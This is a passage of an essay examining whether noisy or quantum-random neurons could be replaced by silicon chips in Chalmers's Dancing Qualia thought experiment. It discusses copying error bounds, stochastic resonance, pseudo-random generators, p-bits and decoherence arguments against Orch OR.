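An opponent could also say that the living backup changes the colour too, because experience depends on the particular cells, not just their kind. The opponent would then avoid the comparison but give up the usual claim that silicon is the wrong sort of material.

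### How accurate does the copy have to be?

No surgeon could carry out exact state copying, because nobody can measure every channel, vesicle and ion in a living circuit, let alone all at once. If the complete state includes unknown quantum states, the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics rules out copying them exactly.

Bian and Abate provide a way to work out how much small errors in the probabilities would matter. Suppose that, whatever one system might do next, the other can match it to within an error ε in the probabilities. After *k* steps, the probability of any observable event can differ between the systems by at most

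1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

They also calculate how well an ideal observer could tell the systems apart. If a fair coin flip determines which system the observer sees, and *d* is the largest difference between the two systems in the probability of any observable event, the observer's best guess is right with probability ½ + ½*d*.

Suppose a step lasts one millisecond and ε is one in a million. After a second, *d* is at most about 0.001, so the ideal observer would be right at most 50.05 per cent of the time. After a minute, the limit is about 53 per cent. After an hour it is almost 99 per cent, which rules out very little. This doesn't harm Chalmers's argument, which depends on whether the person notices a change just after the flip, and a minute is plenty of time for that.

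But ε applies to the whole circuit. If a billion chips make independent errors, keeping the overall error to one in a million could require each chip to be accurate to about one part in 10¹⁵. However, the formula gives the worst case, for an observer who sees every output and knows both systems' probabilities perfectly. The rest of a brain is nothing like that observer, so the error should have to be much larger before the brain would notice it, though nobody knows how large.

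Noise does, however, help to hide errors in copying the state. Suppose a signal keeps 99 per cent of its value at each step and then receives a random kick with a standard deviation of about 0.14. A copying error of 0.001 shifts the expected next value by slightly less than 0.001, which the kick almost completely hides. An ideal observer who knew the true value before the flip could detect the error only 50.14 per cent of the time. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because everything after the next value depends on that value in the same way for both signals. Without noise, the same observer could detect the error every time.

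So the noise that makes a free-running backup drift also makes a slightly inaccurate copy harder to detect. This applies only to features of the circuit that noise keeps disturbing. But if the surgeons got the strength of a synapse wrong, the error could affect the signal for days.

Copying errors might still let the person notice a real difference on rare occasions, but this gives Chalmers's opponent little support. If a change from red to blue raised the chance of reporting a difference from 10 to 11 in 10,000, that would be almost as surprising as a change that didn't raise the chance at all. The extra report would also come from a fault in the copy, and an equally faulty copy made of living neurons could produce it just as well.

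### Does anyone experience the change?

The restated argument shows that the flip doesn't change the person's chance of reporting or judging that his experience has changed. Van Heuveln and colleagues object, on grounds unrelated to noise, that there may be no experience of change to report. They argue that Chalmers confuses a difference between two systems' experiences with one system's experience of a change. They agree that it would be very implausible for colours to dance before someone's eyes without his noticing, but they deny that this happens in the thought experiment.

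To avoid arguing about whether the flip creates a new person, they ask only whether the newly connected physical system experiences a change. That system is called SiliBob after a flip to the silicon cortex, and CarboBob after a flip back to Bob's own cortex. They think the temptation to answer yes comes from picturing an inner viewer in the rest of the brain, who receives first red and then blue from the visual cortex.

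Their own answer is no, because SiliBob remembers the apple as blue. They think the brain reconstructs each past experience with some of the same mechanisms that produced it, rather than storing it in a databank where SiliBob could look up CarboBob's red.

They support this with a variation in which each flip replaces Bob's entire brain. A machine instantly makes a copy from the other material and destroys the old brain. The new SiliBob would be just the same even if there had never been a CarboBob, so he has no reason to feel that anything has changed.

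This variation is less convincing than the argument about memory. Chalmers keeps the replacement small so that nobody can say the flip creates a new person. If the flip replaces the whole brain, it isn't surprising that the new person notices nothing. Van Heuveln and colleagues say the two cases don't differ in any relevant way, but Chalmers limits the size of the replacement on the grounds that they do. He also points out that colour experience may depend on a small part of the visual cortex, in which case the flip could leave nearly all of Bob's brain in place.

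Van Heuveln and colleagues' argument about memory also applies to a small replacement, as long as the replaced part is the one that reconstructs colours. But it implies that SiliBob, staring at the apple, would be sure it had looked blue a moment ago, when Bob had in fact been seeing red. If Bob is the same person throughout, he is badly wrong about an experience he had less than a second earlier, although he is rational and was paying attention. This mistake differs from failing to notice colours that dance before his eyes, but it is hard to believe for much the same reason. Van Heuveln and colleagues can avoid it by treating CarboBob and SiliBob as different subjects, yet they say that nobody can settle the question by appealing to what makes an individual the same.

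State copying helps both sides of this dispute. In a noisy brain, it supports Chalmers's claim that the flip doesn't affect the chance of a report. It also supports the claim his critics need, that SiliBob is in a state he could equally well have reached with the silicon connected all along.

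## Could a deterministic chip do the work of a noisy neuron?

Engineers design most chips to do exactly the same thing every time, but a silicon copy of a noisy neuron has to match the probability of each thing the neuron might do next. An ordinary chip could either leave out the noise and compute only the neuron's average response, or imitate the noise with pseudo-random numbers. Experiments on living cells suggest that leaving out the noise can make the copy inaccurate, but the case against pseudo-random numbers is much weaker.

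### How noise can help a weak signal

Noise can make neurons less accurate, but it can also help a signal get through, an effect called stochastic resonance. A noise-free copy of a neuron therefore might not be an improvement. *What Is Stochastic Resonance* (McDonnell and Abbott, 2009) uses the term for any case where a system's output represents a signal better with noise than without it.

Suppose a neuron fires whenever its input exceeds 1, and a weak signal switches between 0 (off) and 0.8 (on). Without noise, the neuron never fires and the signal is lost. If we add noise that follows a bell curve, the input sometimes crosses the threshold:

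| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of firing, signal on | Chance of firing, signal off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.03 |

With a moderate amount of noise, the neuron fires about a third of the time when the signal is on and hardly ever when it is off. With much more noise, it fires almost as often when the signal is off as when it is on. A noise-free chip with the same threshold would miss the signal.

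This benefit doesn't require true randomness. McDonnell and Abbott point out that the "noise" can be deterministic, even chaotic, and that audio engineers get a similar benefit from pseudo-random numbers when they convert sound to digital form. For example, 0.3 always rounds to 0, so averaging many rounded copies gives 0. But if we add a different offset to each of ten copies before rounding, using evenly spaced offsets from −0.45 to 0.45, three of the copies round to 1 and the average is 0.3. These offsets come from a fixed list, but they preserve the information as well as random ones would, because only their spread matters.

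It is harder to show that brains use their own noise this way. *Stochastic Resonance in Organic Electronic Devices* describes an experiment in which the spikes of touch-sensitive cells in a crayfish's tail followed weak pulses more clearly when the experimenters added noise. But that noise came from outside the animal. McDonnell and Abbott say such experiments show only that neurons *can* benefit from noise. They suggest removing a neuron's natural noise instead, to see whether the neuron stops working properly.

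### Replacing part of a living neuron

Dorval and White (2005), in *Channel Noise is Essential for Perithreshold Oscillations in Entorhinal Stellate Neurons*, had already done something similar with single cells. They studied star-shaped neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. When one of these neurons is close to firing, its voltage slowly rises and falls by a few millivolts. A persistent sodium current helps produce these oscillations and is also the cell's main source of channel noise.

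Dorval and White blocked this current with a drug and used a computer to replace it through a method called dynamic clamp. Every 75 microseconds, the computer read the cell's voltage, calculated how much current the blocked channels would have passed at that voltage, and injected that current through an electrode. The virtual channels had a total conductance of 3 nanosiemens, enough to pass about 0.3 billionths of an ampere near the firing threshold if all of them were open.

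In one version, the virtual channels flickered at random like real ones. In the other, the researchers set the noise term to zero, which left a smooth current that depended on the voltage in the same way. The cell produced the oscillations only with the flickering channels.

The flicker matters so much here because few channels carry the current, so their chance openings don't average out. White, Rubinstein and Kay (2000), in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the size of the noise relative to the current. If *N* channels are each open with probability *p*, then

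size of the fluctuations ÷ average current = √((1 − *p*) / (*N* × *p*))

A single channel of this type has a conductance of about 20 picosiemens, so 3 nanosiemens corresponds to about 150 channels. If a tenth of them are open on average, the current fluctuates by about 24 per cent. The current through a million much smaller channels with the same total conductance would fluctuate by only 0.3 per cent, so a smooth current would imitate them well.

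Computer models support this result. *Stochastically Gating Ion Channels Enable Patterned Spike Firing through Activity-Dependent Modulation* found that a model of the same cell type fired spikes in clusters, as the real cells do, when its channels opened at random, but not when the channels were deterministic. Mittal and Narayanan (2022) argue in *Heterogeneous stochastic bifurcations explain intrinsic oscillatory patterns in entorhinal cortical stellate cells* that noise also keeps the oscillations stable, whereas in models without noise the slightest disturbance can make them collapse.

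The oscillations may matter less in a living brain. In 2008, Fernandez and White found that artificial synaptic input weakened them, and a neuron in a working brain receives synaptic input all the time. But a replacement part should work wherever the original does, and the noise-free part changed what the cell did under the conditions Dorval and White tested.

The random version of the virtual channels probably used pseudo-random numbers, which are produced by a deterministic rule. *Real-time Control*, a page from White's laboratory, describes the system that ran the channels as Linux-based software, and software of this kind normally generates random numbers that way. If Dorval and White's did too, a deterministic rule restored the oscillations in a living neuron. Their result would then suggest that a replacement chip has to include the noise but can compute it.

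Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the neuron replacement Chalmers imagines, because a computer took over part of a living neuron's function while the rest of the cell kept working. But the computer replaced only one current in one cell at a time, in tissue outside the body, so the experiment couldn't test whether the replacement affects consciousness.

### Noise in hearing implants

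Engineers also have a practical reason to imitate neural noise. A cochlear implant lets many deaf people hear by sending electrical pulses to the auditory nerve from electrodes in the inner ear. In a healthy ear, the nerve's fibres fire irregularly even in silence, and neighbouring fibres fire largely independently. Much of this variability disappears when the ear's sensory cells die, and the fibres near an electrode then tend to fire together in response to each pulse.

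Extra nerve fibres are redundant if they all fire together. If 100 fibres each fire when a pulse is stronger than 1, pulses of 1.1 and 1.3 both make all of them fire, so the brain can't tell the two apart. If each fibre has its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 63 fibres fire in response to the weaker pulse and 84 in response to the stronger one. McDonnell and Abbott describe a proposal that healthy hearing uses noise in this way, even for sounds well above the threshold.

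Jay Rubinstein and colleagues (1999), in *Pseudospontaneous activity*, proposed a way to restore irregular firing without adding noise to the implant. They simulated auditory nerve fibres with noisy ion channels and stimulated them with about 5,000 identical, evenly spaced pulses a second. A fibre can't recover fully between such rapid pulses, so chance events in its channels help determine which pulses make it fire. The simulated fibres fired irregularly and independently of one another, so a deterministic device had produced natural-looking noise because it was connected to noisy cells.

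In *Human hearing enhanced by noise* (2000), Fan-Gang Zeng, Qian-Jie Fu and Robert Morse reported that adding a suitable amount of noise helped people detect weak tones, whether they had normal hearing, cochlear implants or implants that stimulate the brainstem. They recommended adding noise to hearing implants.

By 2009, McDonnell and Abbott knew of at least two independent attempts to put these ideas into practice, but most implants still use regular pulses. Tests of whether faster pulses help people understand speech have had mixed results.

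Cochlear implants show that noise can matter to how well an artificial part works with real neurons. People with these implants report hearing sounds, but this doesn't show that silicon can be conscious. The implant sends signals to a living brain, and a critic of Chalmers can say that the brain's neurons produce all the experience.

### A noise term in a memory prosthesis

Dong Song, Theodore Berger and colleagues have worked on a device closer to a backup circuit, meant to help the hippocampus form memories when part of it is damaged. They recorded the spikes entering and leaving one part of the hippocampus, and fitted a model that predicts the output from the input.

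The model in *Nonlinear Dynamic Modeling of Spike Train Transformations for Hippocampal-Cortical Prostheses* (2007) adds up three quantities for each output neuron at each moment. One is the effect *u* of recent input spikes, another is the after-effect *a* of the neuron's own recent spikes, and the third is a random number with standard deviation σ. The model neuron fires if the total reaches a threshold θ. If the random number follows a bell curve, then

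chance of a spike = Φ((*u* + *a* − θ) / σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve value is less than *x*. When *u* + *a* equals the threshold, the chance is 50 per cent. When it is one standard deviation below, the chance is 16 per cent.

The random number represents everything that affects the neuron but isn't in the recordings, including signals from neurons that the electrodes missed. The engineers can fit this model without knowing whether any of the noise comes from indeterminism, and a computer can run it with pseudo-random numbers.

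In 2018, Robert Hampson, Song and colleagues tested a version of the prosthesis on people who already had electrodes in the hippocampus because of epilepsy. Stimulation based on a model of each patient's own neural activity improved performance on memory tasks by about a third. The study didn't compare models with and without noise. The device also stimulated a living hippocampus instead of replacing it, and the study again tested memory, not what produces consciousness.

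### When are pseudo-random numbers good enough?

A chip with a poor pseudorandom number generator can be a bad copy of a noisy neuron. Suppose the chip has to fire with a 50 per cent chance at each step. Its generator multiplies the previous number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16, and the chip fires whenever the result is even. The average rate will be right, but the chip will fire at exactly every second step, because the rule always turns odd numbers into even ones and vice versa.

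A random number generator can pass standard tests and still contain subtle patterns that make it unsuitable for a particular job. In 1992, Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong used several well-regarded generators to simulate a magnet whose properties they could also calculate exactly. Some of the simulations gave clearly wrong answers because hidden patterns in the numbers interacted with the simulation method.

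Engineers would also have to start each chip's generator from a different value. If every chip in a silicon brain used the same generator with the same starting value, all the chips would draw the same numbers at the same time. Each chip would have the right chance of firing, but chips that should vary independently would tend to fire together.

Good generators avoid these problems as far as anyone can tell. Cryptographers design them so that no practical test can distinguish their output from real coin flips without knowing the starting value. Nobody has proved that any generator meets this standard, but some have survived years of determined attacks. A chip replacing a neuron should need to meet a much lower standard, because the rest of the brain isn't analyzing its output to break a code.

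Every generator with a limited memory must eventually repeat itself, but this isn't a practical worry. A generator with 128 bits of memory can pass through as many as 3.4 × 10³⁸ states before it repeats. If a silicon brain drew a million billion numbers a second from it, the sequence could run for about 10¹⁶ years without repeating, nearly a million times the age of the universe.

### Does chance let a machine compute more?

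If a machine with real chance could solve problems that no deterministic machine can, a pseudo-random chip could seem to work for a while and still lack an ability that the neuron has.

In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro considered a computer connected to a device that produces random 0s and 1s. Suppose this machine has a more than 50% chance of printing exactly the members of some set of numbers, even if it takes forever to finish. They proved that an ordinary computer can print the same set, provided it can calculate the device's probability of producing a 1 to any accuracy.

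The ordinary computer does this by working through the possible sequences of random outcomes:

1. It runs the random machine's program on every short sequence of 0s and 1s, then on every longer one.
2. For each number, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that lead the program to print that number.
3. Once the total for a number passes a half, it prints that number.

The random machine prints each number in the set more than half the time and every other number less than half the time, so the totals for numbers in the set eventually pass a half and the other totals never do.

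The proof doesn't address speed. A program that flips 1,000 coins has about 10³⁰¹ possible sequences, far too many to try. In practice, a computer would run the program once with pseudo-random numbers, which usually works but doesn't have the same guarantee. The theorem is also about definite answers, such as which numbers belong to a set. A deterministic computer can't produce an endless stream of real coin flips, and the theorem doesn't imply that it can.

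The condition about the probability matters because some numbers have digits that no step-by-step procedure can calculate. If the random device's probability were such a number, the machine could estimate its digits by counting the device's 1s, and so print output that no ordinary computer could. The chance that a synapse releases its transmitter might be such a number, since in a mathematical sense most numbers are.

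But the brain couldn't make much use of that extra precision. If a synapse's chance of releasing transmitter is near a half, estimating it to within one part in a million takes about 250 billion spikes, or almost 800 years at ten spikes a second. The chance would have changed long before then, because it depends on the synapse's recent activity. A chip whose probability was right to six decimal places would do the same job.

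### Can observation tell a rule from chance?

Charlotte Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions and Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, proved that for any random process in a very broad class, some deterministic system gives the same probabilities for every sequence of observations. Observers see only part of that system's state at any time, and the hidden part determines what they will see next.

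For example, suppose a rule starts with a number between 0 and 1. At each step, it outputs 1 if the number is at least a half and 0 if it is less, then doubles the number and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, the number becomes 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so the outputs are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The rule is deterministic, but if every starting number is equally likely, every sequence of outputs has the same probability as the matching sequence of coin flips. All the apparent randomness comes from the digits of the starting number.

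Some of Werndl's deterministic systems are artificial, because their hidden state is in effect a list of everything that will happen. A critic could fairly dismiss those. But the result also covers more natural systems, such as some models of colliding balls, which look the same as a random process at any given level of accuracy.

This helps explain why recordings of neurons can't show whether neural noise is indeterministic. If a random model fits the recordings, some deterministic model will fit them just as well. Scientists could still prefer one model for other reasons, such as how well it agrees with the rest of physics.

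However, Werndl's result doesn't prove that a real chip can imitate a real neuron. The doubling rule needs a starting number with infinitely many digits. A computer that stored the number in 64 bits would lose one bit at each doubling, and after 64 steps it would output 0 forever. Practical pseudorandom number generators keep mixing a limited number of bits instead of using them up, and people trust them because of testing and years of use.

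### Does the brain have a special kind of noise?

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to scan a brain in detail and run a copy of it on a computer. In a 2008 report, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg suggested that pseudo-random numbers could supply the copy's noise. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, suggests that such numbers might not be enough.

One of Shores's reasons is that brains use quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages, whereas digital computers use separate steps. Bostrom and Sandberg had replied that noise blurs a continuous quantity anyway, so steps smaller than the noise do no harm. But Shores argues that a brain might need noise that can take infinitely many values. He cites research by A. F. Murray on artificial neural networks, in which noise in a continuous signal helped the network learn.

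The original reply seems stronger. Suppose a neuron's voltage covers a range of 150 millivolts and has noise of about 0.5 millivolts. A 16-bit number divides that range into 65,536 steps of about 0.002 millivolts, more than 200 times smaller than the noise. If that were too coarse, 32 bits would make the steps 65,536 times smaller. Noise, usually from pseudo-random numbers, also helps ordinary digital networks learn. So Murray's finding is a good reason to include noise, but it doesn't show that the noise has to be continuous.

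Shores's other reason is that neural noise may be what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called "wild" randomness. In this kind of randomness, slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones, a pattern known as 1/f noise. Extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve, and one event can have effects long afterwards. Shores doubts that a computer could easily imitate this.

But programmers can imitate each of these features. A program can approximate 1/f noise by storing sixteen random numbers and adding them up at every step. It replaces one number at every step, another at every second step, another at every fourth step, and so on. The numbers that rarely change produce large, slow fluctuations and make the current sum depend on numbers drawn long before.

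Extreme events are even easier to produce. If *v* is a random number between 0 and 1, then 1 ÷ √*v* is usually below 2 but occasionally enormous, and in theory its variance is infinite. Neither a computer nor a neuron can produce infinitely large values, and a neuron's voltage stays within a range of roughly 150 millivolts. If pseudo-random numbers still weren't good enough, engineers could use a physical source of noise instead.

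Shores also asks what it would take to copy a slot machine. A perfect physical duplicate might give the same results as the original, which would make the original predictable. A duplicate with its own unpredictable results would seem more faithful to what a slot machine is. For Chalmers's purposes, the duplicate needs only the same probability of each result, which makes it a stochastic isomorph.

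Shores fears that two copies of a person would diverge and so stop being the same person. That could happen without any noise, since two copies who saw different things would soon have different thoughts. Chalmers asks whether the copy would have the same kind of experience while it is in the corresponding state, not whether it would remain the same person for years.

### A test of quantum randomness

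In *Randomness, Quantum Uncertainty, and Emergence* (2025), Schilling proposed training two identical artificial neural networks on the same data to test whether the source of their random numbers makes a difference. One network would get its random numbers from a fixed rule and the other from a quantum process, such as radioactive decay. If the quantum network reliably learned faster or more accurately, the usual view that only the statistics of the numbers matter would be incomplete.

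He hypothesizes that an unknown principle of nature creates order in complex systems by acting within the freedom that quantum uncertainty allows. The random numbers from a single experiment would pass the usual tests for randomness, but patterns should appear over longer periods. He doesn't assume that distant parts of the system share a delicate quantum state, because heat and noise would quickly destroy it in a living body.

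This is a bold guess, and Schilling offers no data to support it. He acknowledges that known physics gives no reason to expect a difference. But the proposal is testable, which makes it more useful than most claims that quantum chance has a special role in the brain.

Two earlier experiments tried a limited version of the comparison. Jordan Bird and colleagues (2020) used each kind of random number to set the starting strengths of the connections in neural networks. Networks started with quantum random numbers were on average 2.8 percentage points more accurate at classifying recordings of brain activity, but only 0.02 points more accurate at recognising handwritten digits. Bird's team trained just 25 networks of each kind for each task, so luck could easily explain the uneven results. Raoul Heese and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison and found no statistically significant difference.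 Neither experiment fed quantum randomness into a network throughout its operation, as Schilling's strongest test would.

Schilling's quantum network would be an electronic machine connected to a quantum source of random numbers, so even if it won, that wouldn't show that neurons are better than silicon. It would suggest that Chalmers's surgeons should build their chips with that kind of source.

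### Is a pseudo-random chip an isomorph?

Suppose a neuron has an objectively random 60 per cent chance of firing at the next step. A chip compares a pseudo-random number with 0.6 and fires if the number is smaller. The current state of the chip's generator determines the next number. If that number will be 0.37, the chip's chance of firing, given its complete state, is 100 per cent, so the chip isn't strictly a stochastic isomorph of the neuron.

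Leaving the pseudo-random generator out of the description doesn't solve the problem, because its hidden state affects the chip's next spike just as fatigue affects a neuron's. So if the brain is truly indeterministic, Chalmers's principle doesn't apply directly to a pseudo-random copy of it.

His argument still works with a small change. Suppose the surgeons roll dice to pick the generator's starting value, and no practical test can distinguish the generator's output from chance. If they also use state copying, then before they roll the dice, anything the person might say or do after the flip is practically as likely as it would be with the neurons in control. The probabilistic version of Dancing Qualia therefore works about as well for a pseudo-random chip as for a truly random one.

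An opponent could say that experience depends on whether a spike happened by chance or by a fixed rule. That difference would then affect what a person experiences without detectably affecting what he says, remembers or judges about it. This view isn't contradictory, but the experiments with noisy neurons don't support it, because noise from a fixed rule could have produced all of their results.

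If the brain is deterministic, the exact positions and speeds of the neuron's molecules fix whether it will fire, just as the generator's state fixes whether the chip will. In both cases, the 60 per cent chance appears only in a description that leaves out these details.

### Silicon that makes its own noise

The surgeons don't have to use pseudo-random numbers, because ordinary electronics is already noisy. Heat makes electrons move randomly, so the voltage on every part of a chip fluctuates. At room temperature, the fluctuation on a capacitor of one femtofarad (a millionth of a billionth of a farad) is about 2 millivolts. The voltages that digital chips use for 0 and 1 are normally much further apart than this, so heat almost never turns one into the other.

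Engineers can also use the noise. Intel's processors have included a physical random-number generator since 2012. Its circuit has two stable states, representing 0 and 1. The processor repeatedly balances the circuit between them, and thermal noise tips it one way or the other. The processor then mixes the resulting bits and usually passes them as fresh starting values to a pseudo-random generator, which uses a fixed rule to stretch a few random bits into many for programs to use.

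The evidence for real chance is stronger for some laboratory devices. In 2025, Gautam Kavuri and colleagues described a public source of random numbers that uses pairs of entangled photons. Measurements on the two photons agree more often than they could if each photon carried its results with it from the start and neither measurement affected the other. A determinist can still explain this, for example by allowing influences faster than light. But nobody has comparable evidence that the noise in neurons is due to chance. If consciousness needed indeterminism, an electronic brain connected to such a device would have a better-tested source of it than a human brain has. However, today's devices are far too slow to provide noise for billions of artificial neurons.

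Other researchers are building chips in which every basic unit is random. A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, keeps switching between 0 and 1, and its input changes how much time it spends in each state. For an input *I*,

chance of being 1 = (1 + tanh *I*) / 2

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With an input of 0, the p-bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a strong input makes it almost certain to be one of them.

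A p-bit can imitate a simple noisy neuron, such as the quiet-or-active unit whose four chances of being active next are 0.1, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.2. A p-bit gives these chances at inputs of about −1.10, 0.20, −1.47 and −0.69, respectively. A small circuit could use the unit's last state and present input to select the right p-bit input, then read the p-bit once it has had time to switch. This would produce a stochastic isomorph of the neuron without any pseudo-random numbers.

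William Borders and colleagues (2019) used a machine built from eight p-bits, each containing a tiny magnet that heat kept flipping, to factor numbers up to 945. In 2024, Nihal Sanjay Singh and colleagues estimated that one such p-bit could replace up to 10,000 ordinary transistors and use about a hundredth of the energy. Generating noise physically can therefore take less hardware and energy than imitating it well.

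By 2025, companies were trying to turn p-bits into products. Extropic, a US start-up, announced a prototype that makes p-bits from ordinary transistors. Its researchers estimated that a full machine could generate simple images using about one ten-thousandth of the energy that graphics processors need. They based that figure on an analysis of the design, so a working machine might do much worse.

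Schilling suggests running his test on memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Their resistance also varies unpredictably, and engineers have used this to improve how networks learn. He is unsure whether this variation is equivalent to the output of a quantum generator, even though the electrons obey quantum mechanics. The same uncertainty applies to ion channels, which also owe much of their noise to heat. Anyone who thinks heat makes neurons indeterministic should therefore expect it to do the same to silicon.

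## Do quantum effects in neurons prevent a silicon copy?

Silicon chips obey quantum mechanics just as neurons do, so the mere fact that neurons are quantum objects can't make them impossible to copy. People who see quantum mechanics as an obstacle usually have one of three more specific claims in mind:

| Claim | What a replacement part would need |
|---|---|
| Quantum events supply some of the brain's randomness | The right probabilities |
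| Neurons sustain quantum coherence that does useful work | The right probabilities, which might take a quantum chip to produce fast enough |
| Some brain processes are uncomputable | Something other than computation |

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as "here" and "there". The parts of a superposition can interfere with each other, as waves do, which wouldn't happen if the system were in just one of those places and nobody knew which. A system is coherent as long as the parts of its superposition can still interfere.

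Of the three claims, only uncomputability would rule out a computed isomorph in principle, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### Quantum chance at the synapse

In 1992, the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that quantum chance helps determine whether a spike makes a synapse release its transmitter. They supposed that something in the release mechanism first has to cross an energy barrier. In classical physics, it could cross only if heat gave it enough energy. In quantum mechanics, a light enough particle also has some chance of tunneling through the barrier without ever having that energy.

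A whole vesicle is far too heavy to tunnel, since it weighs about a million times as much as a sodium ion. Beck and Eccles therefore suggested that the trigger is a much smaller movement inside a molecule, involving about as much mass as a few hydrogen atoms. The 2026 review *Quantum biology* stated that tunnelling can affect both ion channels and transmitter release. That does not establish that tunnelling, rather than heat, determines whether a particular vesicle opens.

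Even if Beck and Eccles are right about tunnelling, it wouldn't prevent the surgeons from replacing neurons with chips. If a synapse has a 30 per cent chance of releasing transmitter, its replacement needs a 30 per cent chance too. The surgeons could even connect the chip to a quantum random-number generator, so that its randomness also came from quantum events.

But Beck and Eccles also thought that a conscious intention could raise the chance of release at many synapses at once. *Consciousness and Energy Processing in Neural Systems* describes their proposal as an account of how people produce intended actions. If the mind could do this to neurons but not to chips, a chip with a fixed 30 per cent chance would be a bad copy. This effect should be measurable. In 10,000 spikes, a 30 per cent chance gives about 3,000 releases, and luck would rarely change the total by more than 100. If an intention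 raised the chance to 40 per cent, there would be about 4,000 releases, but no experiment has found such a shift.

### Do quantum fluctuations average out?

The neuroscientist Peter Jedlicka argues in *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis* (2017) that small quantum fluctuations may grow in a system as nonlinear as the brain. He therefore thinks it can be misleading to assume, as many scientists do, that they cancel out in anything as large as a neuron. He made a similar case in 2014 against the view that brains are deterministic.

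If a quantum event changed a neuron's voltage by a billionth of a millivolt and the difference doubled every 5 milliseconds, it would reach about one millivolt after 30 doublings, or 150 milliseconds. That is enough to change when some neurons fire. The doubling time is hypothetical, but in Nolte and colleagues' simulation of the cortex, tiny disturbances also grew until they affected the whole circuit.

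Jedlicka acknowledges that no direct experimental evidence shows quantum events playing this role in neurons. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) recounts how neuroscientists answered when the philosopher Mark Balaguer asked them about it. Sebastian Seung told him that whether synapses and spikes are truly random is more a question for physics. Christof Koch said that nobody knew how much of the randomness comes from quantum fluctuations and how much from ordinary heat.

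If Jedlicka is right, he strengthens Aides's case, but he gives no reason to think silicon couldn't match the neurons' probabilities. Amplifying a chance event makes it matter more, but a chip could still copy the event's probability.

### The Penrose–Hameroff proposal

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff make much bolder claims. Their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), is about microtubules. These are hollow protein tubes, roughly 24 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, that help cells keep their shape and move materials around.

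According to the theory, the proteins in these tubes enter superpositions and carry out quantum computations. Hameroff (2012), in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, identifies moments of consciousness with these computations and suggests there may be 40 a second. He thinks microtubules in many neurons take part together because they are entangled, which means that describing the state of each one separately would not fully describe the quantum state they share.

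Penrose thinks that gravity brings each superposition to an end. Matter bends space and time, so a superposition of two arrangements of matter is also a superposition of two slightly different shapes of space and time. He proposes that nature tolerates this only for a limited time:

time before collapse ≈ ħ / *E*

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements. For a collapse every 25 milliseconds, or 40 a second, *E* must be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. That is roughly a trillionth of the heat energy of one molecule at body temperature, so the superposition would need extraordinary protection from its surroundings.

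### How long could a superposition last in a neuron?

A superposition loses coherence when its surroundings pick up information about which state the system is in. Physicists call this decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly it would happen in a neuron.

When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, each of those ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. One collision with a water molecule is enough to reveal which side an ion is on. If there are *N* ions and each has Λ collisions a second, then

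decoherence time ≈ 1 / (*N* × Λ)

A single ion would stay coherent for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so a million ions together would stay coherent for only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A spike takes far longer, about a thousandth of a second.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink that travels along the tube's pattern of electric charge, and supposed that it was in a superposition of two places at once. He calculated that nearby ions would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, even ignoring collisions with water. The kink would need about five million times as long to travel along a short tube.

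Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition. Khan, Huang and colleagues agree in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), explaining that Tegmark assumed a separation of tens of nanometres, whereas Orch OR calls for femtometres (millionths of a nanometre). This and other corrections raise the decoherence time to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.

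This is a fair point about the model, but 10⁻⁴ seconds is still 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond computation. Hagan and his colleagues hoped that ordered water and a protein gel around the microtubules could extend coherence long enough. They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes coherence last longer at higher temperatures, which seemed absurd to them. In 2004, *Quantum Models of Mind* answered that their criticism assumed the wrong temperature regime.

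The small separation also creates a difficulty for the theory. It protects the superposition by ensuring that it barely affects its surroundings, but those surroundings include the rest of the neuron, so the superposition can't do much to control a spike. Supporters can say that it affects the neuron only once it collapses, but they then need a mechanism that turns a difference of femtometres into a difference in firing. Tegmark similarly argues that, in any theory of this kind, the hidden quantum system decoheres as soon as it exchanges information with neurons, because they are constantly decohering.

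Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp reached the same conclusion in their essay *Quantum mechanics in the brain* (2006). Neurons communicate through spikes and transmitters, which involve thousands of ions or molecules in a warm, wet environment. Koch and Hepp argued that this destroys any coherence, so neurons can send one another only classical information. They also saw no sign that the brain needs a quantum computer, since quantum algorithms are known to give a large advantage only on certain problems, such as factoring large numbers.

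Decoherence doesn't count against every quantum theory of mind. The physicist Henry Stapp replied to Tegmark in a paper with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). His theory predicts rapid decoherence and relies on it, and allows a person's thoughts to influence the brain in another way. Like Beck and Eccles's idea about intentions, it therefore raises the question of whether thoughts could influence silicon in the same way.

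### Experiments on microtubules

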